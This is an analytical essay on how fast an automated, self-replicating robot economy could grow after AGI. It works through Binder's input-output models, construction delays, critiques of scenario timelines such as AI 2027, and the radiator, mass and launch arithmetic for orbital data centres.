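Denain and Rivière left out robots that help build more robots. Once robots can do that and AI can direct them, making more goods no longer takes more people, so output can compound. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains why this doesn't happen yet. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Doubling the number of factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, owners could put most of their output into new factories, which would help build the next ones.

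The argument needs no new technology beyond AGI and the robots it controls. Economists usually expect growth in rich countries to depend on new ideas, because the workforce is roughly fixed. An economy that manufactures its workers can grow by making more of them with the methods it already has. Binder measures growth in physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, rather than in GDP, because goods would become so cheap that GDP could be misleading.

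### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use two methods to estimate that an automated industry would take about a year to double for the first time. One method uses the yearly output from each dollar of capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure), and the other uses the time a robot takes to earn back its cost.

In 2017 the United States had about $34 trillion of business capital and public infrastructure, according to Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. GDP that year was about $19.5 trillion, or 57 cents for each dollar of capital. If all of that output went into new capital and about 7% of the stock wore out each year, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of about 50% a year and double in about 17 months. If robots also kept the same equipment running for twice as many hours, the stock would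 double in about eight months. Both figures assume that the people and buildings now providing services such as haircuts and legal advice could produce machines instead.

For the payback method, Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock. It would earn about $260,000 a year and repay its cost in six weeks. A more cautious calculation might assume a price of $100,000, a 16-hour day and work worth $15 an hour, which gives a payback time of about 14 months.

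Payback time is a poor guide to doubling time, even when the inputs are right. A robot's work is worth $30 an hour only if it has machines, buildings and materials to work with. If robots doubled every few weeks and everything else grew more slowly, the extra robots would have little to do and their earnings would fall. A six-week payback suggests that investors would buy robots as fast as factories could make them, but it doesn't determine how fast the factories could multiply.

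### Rats, fruit flies and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar expect better technology to eventually shorten the doubling time from about a year to days. They support this with an analogy to animals. With unlimited food, brown rats can double their numbers in about seven weeks and fruit flies in two or three days. Since animals obey the same physics as robots, physics allows a complicated machine to copy itself that fast.

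But rats eat food that already contains the proteins, fats and sugars they need, much like a robot factory that buys finished motors and chips. A full count would have to include the fields that grow the grain. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better example because it grows from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It can double in a couple of days, and one reader of Forethought's note cited it to argue that solar panels need not take a year to generate the energy used to make them.

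Duckweed makes only more duckweed, though. It grows at everyday temperatures, mostly out of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, whereas making steel and silicon requires furnaces. Binder's objection to algae, that they can't supply or transmit electricity, also applies to duckweed. *AI 2027* tries to get around such objections in an appendix by imagining other species that turn algae into useful products for floating factories. The factories would then have to double as well, and the algae's growth rate can't be used to estimate how fast they could.

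Body size also affects doubling time. Elephant herds grow by at most about 7% a year, so they need at least about ten years to double. Flies multiply quickly partly because they are small, so they are a better model for tiny machines than for 60 kg robots working in buildings the size of a car plant. The fly analogy is good evidence that physics allows doubling in days, but it doesn't show when engineers could achieve this.

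### The fastest rate for a whole supply chain

Factories, mines and power plants supply each other, so they can keep growing only if they all grow together. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can do this if it reinvests everything. An economy with two industries is enough to show the method:

- In the steel industry, each machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
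- In the machine industry, each machine builds 2 new machines a year, and each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel.

In a simplified model, nobody consumes anything, machines never wear out, and each machine can build two more a year. If making steel took no machines, the stock of machines would grow at a rate of 2 a year and double in about four months. But each machine that builds others uses 20 tonnes of steel a year, which takes two steelmaking machines to supply. So out of 300 machines, 200 make steel and 100 build 200 new machines a year. The growth rate is 200/300, or 0.67 a year, and the stock doubles in about 12 months.

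The same result comes from two equations. Let *s* be the yearly output of steel in tonnes, *m* the yearly output of machines and *g* the growth rate:

*s* = 10*m*

*m* = *g* × (*s*/10 + *m*/2)

The bracket adds up the machines at work in the two industries. Replacing *s* with 10*m* gives *m* = 1.5*gm*, so *g* = 2/3.

Any other split between the industries is slower. With 150 machines in each, there is enough steel for only 150 new machines a year, and doubling takes about 17 months. If machine-builders worked twice as fast, the growth rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.8, because they would need twice as much steel.

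For a real economy, the equations become

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for equipment that wears out, and *B* the equipment it has to own. Only one growth rate and one mix of industries solve this with every industry producing something.

### American industry without workers

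Binder filled in *A*, *B* and *D* using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other official data gave the equipment each industry owns, how fast it wears out and how many hours factories run. Binder then replaced all labour with two new industries.

One of the two new industries builds $30,000 robots, each of which does the work of about four full-time employees. Binder assumed that this industry buys a mixture of what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy, and that its factories resemble car plants. The other industry runs data centres, which cost $425,000 per eight-chip server to build and equip.

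The table gives the resulting doubling times in months for four levels of machine use. "Full shifts" means no machine is idle during a plant's current working hours. "Emergency" means every plant runs day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance. "Every hour" means plants never stop. Each row includes the effects in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full shifts | Emergency | Every hour |
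|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output consumed | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, so it would double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. The same method gave similar rates for other rich countries. Binder found no reliable Chinese data but expects China to be somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

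By the figures in Part 1, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18 in the emergency case, before accounting for mining and delay. Binder's article claims that such an increase would not change the growth rate significantly, but the difference is large for a scenario with a date attached.

The last row depends on how much people want to consume now. Binder used a standard formula from the economist Frank Ramsey, which subtracts a rate for impatience from the maximum growth rate and divides the result by a number that reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An impatience rate of 10% a year and a divisor of 1.5 closely reproduce the row. Binder's article gives a simpler example where an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This example seems to leave out delays and costlier mining,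 which would raise the doubling time to about 26 months.

One reader asked why anyone would keep reinvesting, since no consumer wants a new car every other day. Binder answers that countries and companies would do it to keep up with each other. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is an interview with Binder about this and other parts of the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks Binder's analyses give very little evidence of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the analyses estimate a maximum growth rate, and competition is a reason to expect high investment but does not show how high it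 would be.

The rate also assumes that the economy already has the best mix of industries, in which machinery makes up 17% of output. Machinery makes up 1% of output in the United States today, and shifting to that mix would take several years.

### What delay does to growth

A factory produces nothing until builders finish it. To calculate the effect, suppose that each unit of working capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and that new capital takes *τ* years to come into use. The capital *K* that starts work today is then what the stock produced *τ* years ago:

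d*K*/d*t* = *a* × *K*(*t* − *τ*)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller *τ* years ago by a factor of e^(−*gτ*). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

The earlier comparison of build times and order backlogs used this formula with *a* = 1. Since *g* appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve for it is to guess a value and repeatedly put each result back into the formula. With *a* = 0.8 and a delay of six months, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.54 on the right-hand side. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, putting in 0.61 gives 0.59, and the values settle at 0.594.

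| Delay | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months |

When *a* is 0.8, a two-year delay roughly doubles the doubling time, from 10 months to 22. Growth continues because a delay has less effect when growth is slower. The delay also reduces the proportional benefit of better machines. Raising *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 would halve the doubling time without a delay, from 10 months to 5, but would cut it by only about a third with the delay, from 22 months to 15.

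The formula treats all capital alike. Binder's full model has separate delays for buildings and equipment, and when both take six months it gives almost the same growth rate as the formula, 0.58 per year. Delays of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lower the rate to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. Equipment makes up about half the capital, so slow construction holds back only part of the economy.

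The right delay for a test is the average time a piece of the factory waits for construction to finish. Builders add materials gradually, so this is only about half the construction time. A six-month project therefore counts as a three-month delay, and the two-year delay in the table corresponds to a four-year project. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews could build them in three to six months.

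### Choosing methods for cheap labour

American factories of 2017 used methods suited to expensive workers and cheap loans. In Binder's model, robots and computing do the same work for about 8% of today's wages, and getting equipment sooner becomes far more valuable. In Part 3 of the series, Binder recalculated the growth rate using only current or past industrial methods that suit those conditions.

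The surest saving is to remove whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's later years are worth almost nothing. Companies could also bring average plants closer to the best ones and use more robots with less machinery.

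Older production methods often used less machinery per tonne of output. Binder therefore let a computer choose the best method for each of 97 kinds of goods from the American tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. A 1947 steel mill might need ten times as many workers as a modern one, but once robots do the work, it is the better choice because it needs less machinery.

| Methods (emergency use, short delays, everything reinvested) | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
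|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With the other three changes too | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| No human needs, older methods for the goods easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with most of the changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4 to 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The longer end is better supported because the shorter end relies on figures for how cheaply each kind of equipment could be made, and Anthropic's Claude supplied the upper estimates of those savings without measurements behind them. Binder also didn't recalculate how fast the new methods would use up ores and fuels. Using the same allowance for consumption as before lengthens the estimate to roughly 7 to 14 months.

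*AI 2027* has a self-supplying zone doubling in about a year, which agrees with Part 1. Its faster growth path implies a doubling time of seven or eight months, which agrees with Part 3. romeo's monthly doubling would need a growth rate of 8.3 a year, more than four times Binder's highest rate.

### What the tables could hide

Binder's results come from averages of old data, and the errors could go either way. Binder argues that using 2017 methods makes the estimate cautious, because that economy was built around human workers and larger output usually brings savings. But the equipment figures cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, and each detailed industry is assigned its group's average. That average could hide an industry whose equipment is unusually expensive or slow-growing, so the tables might not show a shortage of advanced chips.

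When Binder divided the American economy into 45 industries instead of 398, the growth rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54, so averaging seems to lower the estimate overall. This is only partly reassuring, because the result covers many industries at once and isn't evidence about a single supplier such as ASML.

The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy and assumes that domestic factories, using American methods, could make everything the country now imports. A real special economic zone would lack most of those industries. It could buy their products from outside at first, but its suppliers would then have to grow as fast as the zone. In Part 4 of the series, Binder writes that the long supply chains for transport equipment, robots and chips could slow growth more than energy does, and that they are harder to analyse from basic physics.

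Long supply chains already account for most of the doubling time. With offices and similar costs removed, the slowest industry Binder lists is oil and gas extraction, which takes about 40 days to produce the equivalent of all the oil and gas that went into its own equipment. On its own, it could grow at a rate of 9 a year. The whole economy reaches only 1.15 because every industry also has to supply the others, just as steel limited the machine-builders in the two-industry example.

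*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a think-tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, includes the argument that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP, which is about five doublings. Binder agrees about oil, and finds that switching to electricity would slow growth. In the emergency case with robot costs included, the doubling time would be about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and batteries.

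The essay also notes that rich countries struggle to sustain growth of even 3% a year. Those economies depended on human workers, so their record doesn't refute Binder, but it does show how completely a yearly doubling depends on full automation.

### Work that robots cannot do

Automation might leave a few tasks that only people can do. Binder replies that people who lose other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before the economy ran out of workers. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in the meantime. If people had to do one task in five, the limit would come after little more than two doublings.

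This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. Suppose one remaining task is fitting precision gears, and only a few thousand people know how. A displaced lawyer couldn't do it without training, so production could stall long before it grew 20-fold. The problem would be worst in the first year or two, the period most scenarios focus on. A tester should therefore ask which tasks remain and how long they take to learn, as well as how many there are.

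Binder also treats the time companies need to adopt AGI as a delay that cannot prevent the explosion. Binder calls a few years of adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. As with regulation, though, a delay of a few years can still make a scenario's date wrong.

### Smaller machines

Some critics think scenarios such as *AI 2027* assume growth that is too slow. One reader complained that the main story of *AI 2027* has human-sized robots building factories for more human-sized robots, although a superintelligence would have strong reasons to design the smallest machine that can copy itself. A co-author agreed with the main point. Another reader replied that the scenario does discuss insects and algae, but only in a section that readers have to open separately.

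A small workshop can make its own weight in products sooner than a large one, because a cutting tool moving at the same speed gets through a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. An engineer who commented on Binder's series used this to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks for an economy built at one-fifth scale. The estimate also includes gains from running around the clock and using short-lived equipment. This scaling doesn't apply to ovens, electric motors or anything that depends on the flow of heat.

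The engineer's plan would let the tiny economy multiply first, then use it to build full-sized goods. This might work for machine shops but is harder to apply to power lines, mines or large turbines, and nobody has yet built a small industrial system that makes all its own parts. The critics argue for going smaller still, with engineered organisms or nanotechnology, but their argument depends on millions of superintelligent researchers solving problems that human laboratories have not. They argue that automated laboratories could run enormous numbers of experiments at once, but they don't estimate how many experiments would have to be done one after another.

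The shape of the robot has little effect on industrial growth in Binder's model. Binder chose humanoids as a cautious example and expects specialised machines, such as self-driving lorries and excavators, to do much of the work more cheaply. Because making robots takes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, better or smaller robots would speed up growth only slightly unless the furnaces, presses and buildings around them shrank as well.

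## How long the first doubling takes

The American economy would need years to reach the maximum growth rates that Binder calculates, because it makes too few machines and metals. The two-industry economy, for example, doubles in about 12 months when all 300 of its machines make steel or build machines. If 270 of them instead make shoes and can do nothing else, the other 30 still double in about 12 months. But the whole economy doubles only once those 30 have grown by 300 machines, which takes 3.6 years. By then more than half the machines help to make others, and the next doubling takes about a year and a half.

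### Where each addition comes from

Stock-and-flow accounting is a way to catch scenarios that skip this step. For each stock, a tester writes

closing amount = opening amount + additions − wear

and then finds the industry that made the additions. That industry's output has to cover everything its customers take. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this balance for every industry:

output = goods other industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment + household consumption + net exports

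If the additions don't fit into the output, the industry has to expand first or some other customer has to go without.

By the earlier estimate, *AI 2027* has about 3 million robots at the end of 2028, and factories add 17 million during 2029, bringing the total to 20 million if none wear out. At $30,000 each, the new robots would cost $510 billion, about a fifth of what the United States invested in buildings and equipment in 2017, so money would not stop the programme. But if all 17 million were humanoids, the output of planetary gears would have to grow 34-fold. Gear makers would then need far more machine tools, which toolmakers would have to deliver in 2028 while also equipping the robot factories. The scenario gives the year-end number of robots but not the output of gears or machine tools.

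### A small automated sector in a large economy

Binder has modelled the transition to an automated economy in two ways. The simpler model treats all automated production as one sector that reinvests everything it makes, so that its capital *K* grows at a rate *g*. Investors also give it a share *f* of the ordinary economy's output *Y* each year:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

The sector starts from nothing, so after *t* years it has

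*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Let *v* be the capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. If the ordinary economy stays the same size, total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces *Y*, which takes capital of *vY*. Putting *vY* in place of *K* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*f*)

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure, and its GDP in 2017 was $19.5 trillion, so *v* is about 2.6. About 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, which is a rough ceiling for *f* because the rest includes things an automated factory can't use, such as haircuts and restaurant meals. With *g* at 0.6, a doubling time of 14 months, *gv*/*f* is 12. The natural logarithm of 1 + 12 is 2.56, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 4.3 years for the first doubling.

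The table shows the years until total output doubles, for other values of *f* and *g*.

| Share of output invested, *f* | Sector doubles every 28 months (*g* = 0.3) | Every 14 months (*g* = 0.6) | Every 7 months (*g* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 14.6 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 22.2 | 12.3 | 6.7 |

Cutting the investment share *f* from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, makes the wait only about three times as long. Halving *f* halves the sector's capital at any date, and the sector can make up the difference by doubling once more. Each halving therefore delays the result by at most one doubling time, which is 14 months in the middle column. With Binder's own inputs, the wait is about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%.

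The investment share matters more for a scenario that gives a date, since investing 1% instead of 13% delays the first doubling by four years. Doubling the self-copying rate *g* from 0.6 to 1.2 only cuts the wait at 13% investment from 4.3 years to 2.7, because early on the sector gets most of its equipment from outside.

The formula also implies that little changes at first. With *f* at 13% and *g* at 0.6, the automated sector produces 7% as much as the ordinary economy after one year, 19% after two and 42% after three. Total output first doubles 4.3 years from the start, doubles again 1.7 years later, and doubles a third time 1.4 years after that.

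### Seventy-one industries

The more detailed model uses the 2017 American tables, with the economy grouped into 71 industries to keep the computation manageable. The program works like a planner who decides at every moment how hard to run each industry and how much new equipment to give it. The planner has to follow these rules:

- An industry can stand idle, but it can't produce more than its equipment allows.
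- Its output has to cover what other industries use up, what wears out, what people consume and what goes into new equipment.
- Equipment stays in its industry until it wears out.
- People consume as much of everything as they do now. Trade with other countries also stays the same, so every extra machine has to come from a domestic factory.

A planner with enough time should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries, whatever goods the planner ultimately wants, and switch to making those goods only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

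In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Both industries are small today compared with what fast growth needs. Primary metals make up 0.6% of American output but would make up 6.7% in the mix of industries that grows fastest. Doubling a small industry takes little equipment, and the machinery industry can make much of its own. Construction takes somewhat longer.

Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest to grow of the industries that growth depends on. They are already large, so the planner has less spare output to redirect to them, and power plants and lines cost a lot for each unit of energy they deliver. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities output as probably the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years each doubling of utilities output takes when new equipment works immediately.

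| Assumptions | First doubling | Second | Third | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as now | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants used as now | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants running day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on how long the first doubling takes. Running plants day and night shortens it considerably, partly because existing plants then produce more before new ones are built. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its long-run pace.

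Robots can double every year or faster, while electricity takes several years to double for the first time. In the model, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. This difference explains an apparent conflict with Forethought, whose tentative doubling time of about a year is for the number of robots.

### Delays and saving

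The same model has versions with construction delays. Binder considers an average delay of about four to six months realistic for robot crews. This table gives the years to the first doubling of utilities output and the additional years to the second, assuming plants run day and night.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond today's consumption | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
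| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

The first doubling takes four to five years under the most plausible combinations. That is close to the fastest on record for a large country, since China took about five years to double its electricity output in the 2000s.

The model may slightly overstate the effect of delays at the start, because it begins with no projects under way, while a real economy would have factories and power plants half built on the day AGI arrived. But its saving rates are optimistic. With consumption held at today's level, the invested share passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. People who saw output growing that fast would probably want to consume some of it. The 50% row is a better guide, though even that would require a large change in behaviour or a government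 that forced people to save.

### Scrapping houses and consuming less

*AI 2027* expects its special economic zones to grow faster at first by buying from the ordinary economy and stripping it for parts. Buying helps, and the share *f* in the simple model measures how much, but stripping adds very little. If the planner is allowed to demolish existing buildings and equipment and reuse what they contain, utilities output doubles at most a few months sooner, even when crews recover an unrealistically high share of the value.

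Most of the country's $50 trillion of capital is in use making things people need. Compared with the fastest-growing mix, the surplus is mainly houses, shops, offices and hospitals, and an empty house contains little that a power plant or a steel mill could use. Car factories are more useful, but they aren't surplus, because motor vehicles make up 1.8% of output today and 6.2% in the fastest-growing mix. A country that converted its car plants to make humanoids would need other plants to build the trucks and excavators.

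Consuming less than today would barely speed up the first doubling either. Factories that make durable goods such as cars and furniture could make equipment instead, but these goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the tables, and postponing them has a negligible effect. Most of the rest is services. Closing every hair salon, for example, would free barbers, whom an automated economy doesn't need, and very little useful equipment. Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because by then the limit is how fast the machinery, metal and construction industries can expand. Growing consumption slows the first doubling moderately. In one version, consumption rises steadily from the second year, and the first doubling takes 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

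### Before the clock starts

The model starts with an economy in which robots and AI can already do all the work and every investor wants to expand. Several things could happen between the arrival of AGI and that point, and some could shorten the first doubling while others could lengthen it.

Investors would first have to believe in the opportunity and raise money for it. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise in the short run. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The first automated building projects would probably take longer than later ones because crews would still be learning to run them.

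Full automation may come gradually. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who studied past growth, compare an economy to a chain in which the least productive tasks hold back total output. In their calculations, productivity growth falls sharply if the set of automated tasks stops expanding, even if the machines doing those tasks keep improving quickly. If robots learned to weld three years before they learned to wire a substation, the four years would be counted only from when they could do both.

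A growth model by Rappaport, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, gives another reason for caution. In it, installing one kind of capital becomes much more expensive the faster companies do it. That capital stays scarce, which discourages investment in the equipment that works alongside it, even if the scarce capital earns only a small share of income. With this cost included, the model matches how countries that started out poor have grown. Binder's calculation has no such cost, because expanding an industry twice as fast takes twice the materials. Advanced chips and precision gears may well behave like Rappaport's scarce capital, but dividing the economy into only 71 industries combines both with other products in larger groups.

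The model also omits factors that would shorten the first doubling. By the time AI can do all the work, industry will probably have shifted some way towards automation and capital goods, so the starting mix would be better than in 2017. The model also assumes 2017 production methods throughout, although robot crews could use faster ones in new factories from the start.

Forethought describes a stage before robots take over in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Binder's model has no such stage. Unless factories also used energy and materials far more efficiently, ten times the output would need roughly ten times the electricity and steel, and utilities expand more slowly than any other industry. Productivity in the wartime aircraft plants also rose far less than tenfold. AI direction could certainly help badly run factories,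 but a smaller gain, perhaps a doubling in the best cases, seems easier to defend. That would still bring the first doubling forward.

### Dating a scenario

A scenario that applies the long-run doubling time from its first day makes the economy too large on every later date. With plants running day and night and no construction delays, three doublings would take 2.9 years at the long-run rate but take 4.9 years in the 71-industry model. With plants used as they are now, they would take 3.9 and 7.7 years. Most of the gap comes from the first doubling, and it grows very little after the third. A tester can therefore correct such a scenario by postponing its later dates by two to four years, plus an allowance for construction delays. At a one-year doubling time, an error of two years makes the economy four times too large.

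The correction depends on which economy the writer means. In *AI 2027*, each zone's economy doubles in about a year or less from 2028. That could be true of a small zone, because outside suppliers provide most of its equipment at first. In the simple model, the automated sector nearly triples during its second year. But in *AI 2027*, robots and factories also fill the old zones, new zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, two years after the physical work begins. At that point, the automated sector in the simple model produces less than 40% as much as the ordinary economy, even with a doubling time of seven and a half months and all of America's physical investment going into automation. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that superintelligent AI would invent equipment that costs far less per unit of output, which would lower *v*. Their date for the ocean would then depend on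 new technology as well as on robots copying themselves.

romeo's scenario is less exposed to this mistake. Its superintelligence takes charge of nearly a billion robots in 2035, after years of ordinary industrial growth, so much of the shift towards machinery could already have happened.

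## Data centres in orbit and structures around the Sun

Some scenarios move industry into space once it runs short of land, power or cooling on Earth. Companies already plan to do this on a small scale by putting AI data centres on satellites. The largest version is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures much of its output. Launch capacity limits how many satellites can be deployed, and building a swarm depends on machines that can copy themselves away from Earth.

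### The plans for orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists their altitudes as 500 to 2,000 km. According to the same notice, SpaceX also asked for waivers from the rules that require operators to launch on schedule and post a bond, so the million is an upper limit with no launch deadline. The European Space Agency counts 16,910 satellites now in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026).

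SpaceX expects its first AI satellites "as early as 2028", according to its investor filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In August, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin server rack would launch earlier, in the last quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028", according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026).

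SpaceX's first satellite design, AI1, carries about one server rack. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reports 120 kilowatts (kW) of sustained computing power, 150 kW at peak and roughly 70 kW per ton.

Google's Project Suncatcher is a research programme without a deployment date. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of 81 satellites that fly within a kilometre of a central one and exchange data by laser. They would orbit along the line between day and night, where a solar panel gets almost constant sunshine and collects up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitude.

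### How much radiator a gigawatt needs

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all of it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a flat panel that radiates from both faces sheds

*q* = 2 × *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

watts per square metre. Here *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, *T* is the panel's absolute temperature and *ε* is its emissivity, which is about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. At 300 K, *q* is about 830 watts, so a gigawatt of computing needs 1.2 square kilometres of panel. Hotter panels can be much smaller:

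| Panel temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 0.83 kW | 1.2 km² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1.07 kW | 0.93 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1.53 kW | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2.61 kW | 0.38 km² |

These figures leave out the heat that the panel absorbs from the Earth. At an altitude of 600 km, this heat is about 0.1 kW per square metre, and including it raises the panel area needed at 300 K to about 1.4 square kilometres.

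AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiators. To shed 120 kW, they would have to run at about 48 °C, or 56 °C counting heat from the Earth. Chips on Earth can already be cooled with liquid at around 45 °C, so the design is demanding but physically reasonable. If the 110 square metres included both faces of the panels, the panels would have to run above 100 °C, which is too hot for present chips.

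At the efficiency Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for Starlink satellites, a gigawatt needs about 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels, roughly three times the radiator area. Computing in orbit eases the Earth's heat limit but does not remove it, because an upright panel at 600 km sends about a quarter of its heat towards the ground.

### Tonnes, launches and satellites

At 70 kW per ton, each AI1 weighs about 1.7 tonnes. The table converts several claims into launches of Starship V3, which SpaceX designed to carry 100 tonnes and be fully reusable.

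| Claim | Satellites | Mass | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,300 | 14,300 tonnes | 143 |
| Anthropic's 50 GW, if it were all in orbit | 417,000 | 714,000 tonnes | 7,100 |
| SpaceX's million satellites (120 GW) | 1 million | 1.7 million tonnes | 17,000 |
| 1,000 GW a year | 8.3 million a year | 14.3 million tonnes a year | 143,000 a year |

By its own count, SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit by the end of March 2026, on about 650 launches over 18 years. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would weigh almost twice that.

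SpaceX's mass figure may also be optimistic. A rack of the kind that AI1 replaces weighs nearly 1.4 tonnes on Earth, which leaves only a few hundred kilograms for everything else. If panels weigh 1 kg per square metre and radiators 5 kg, the racks, panels and radiators for a gigawatt weigh about 18,000 tonnes, not counting structure, engines and shielding. SpaceX would have to make the racks much lighter to reach its figure.

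SpaceX flew its Falcon rockets 31 times in 2021 and about 165 times in 2025, so launches doubled roughly every 20 months. Starship made 12 test flights between April 2023 and May 2026, and SpaceX expected it to deliver its first payloads in the second half of 2026. If Starship flies ten times with cargo in 2027 and its flight rate then grows as fast as Falcon's did, it would reach 143 flights a year in late 2033, enough to launch one gigawatt annually. Launching a gigawatt in 2028 would be faster than any precedent, although a few test satellites by then would be ordinary progress.

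A fleet of a million satellites would also need 200,000 replacements a year if each satellite lasts five years, the lifetime Google assumes. That would take more than nine Starship flights a day and a factory that finishes about 550 satellites a day. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts the number of Starlink satellites launched since 2019 at just over 10,000. The replacements would need 24 GW of chips a year, nearly all the AI chips that Enverus expects the world to make in 2030.

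In the same document, SpaceX expects Starship to lift "millions of tons of mass per year". Even one million tonnes would take 27 flights a day. Propellant would not prevent this, because the satellites on each Starship would collect as much energy as its roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane contain in about three months. The harder part is building the rockets and launch pads and turning them around that quickly.

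### The price of a launch

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch costs to stop being prohibitive at about $200 per kilogram. Spread over five years, launching a Starlink satellite at that price would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt it generates, while American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power. They project the price with a learning curve, which assumes that it falls 20% each time the total mass ever launched doubles:

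price = $1,800 × 0.8^*n*

Here *n* is the number of doublings since Falcon Heavy's first flight, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in all. Reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes. Launching that much by 2035 would take about 180 Starship flights a year if each carries 200 tonnes, or about 360 if each carries 100 tonnes, as V3 does.

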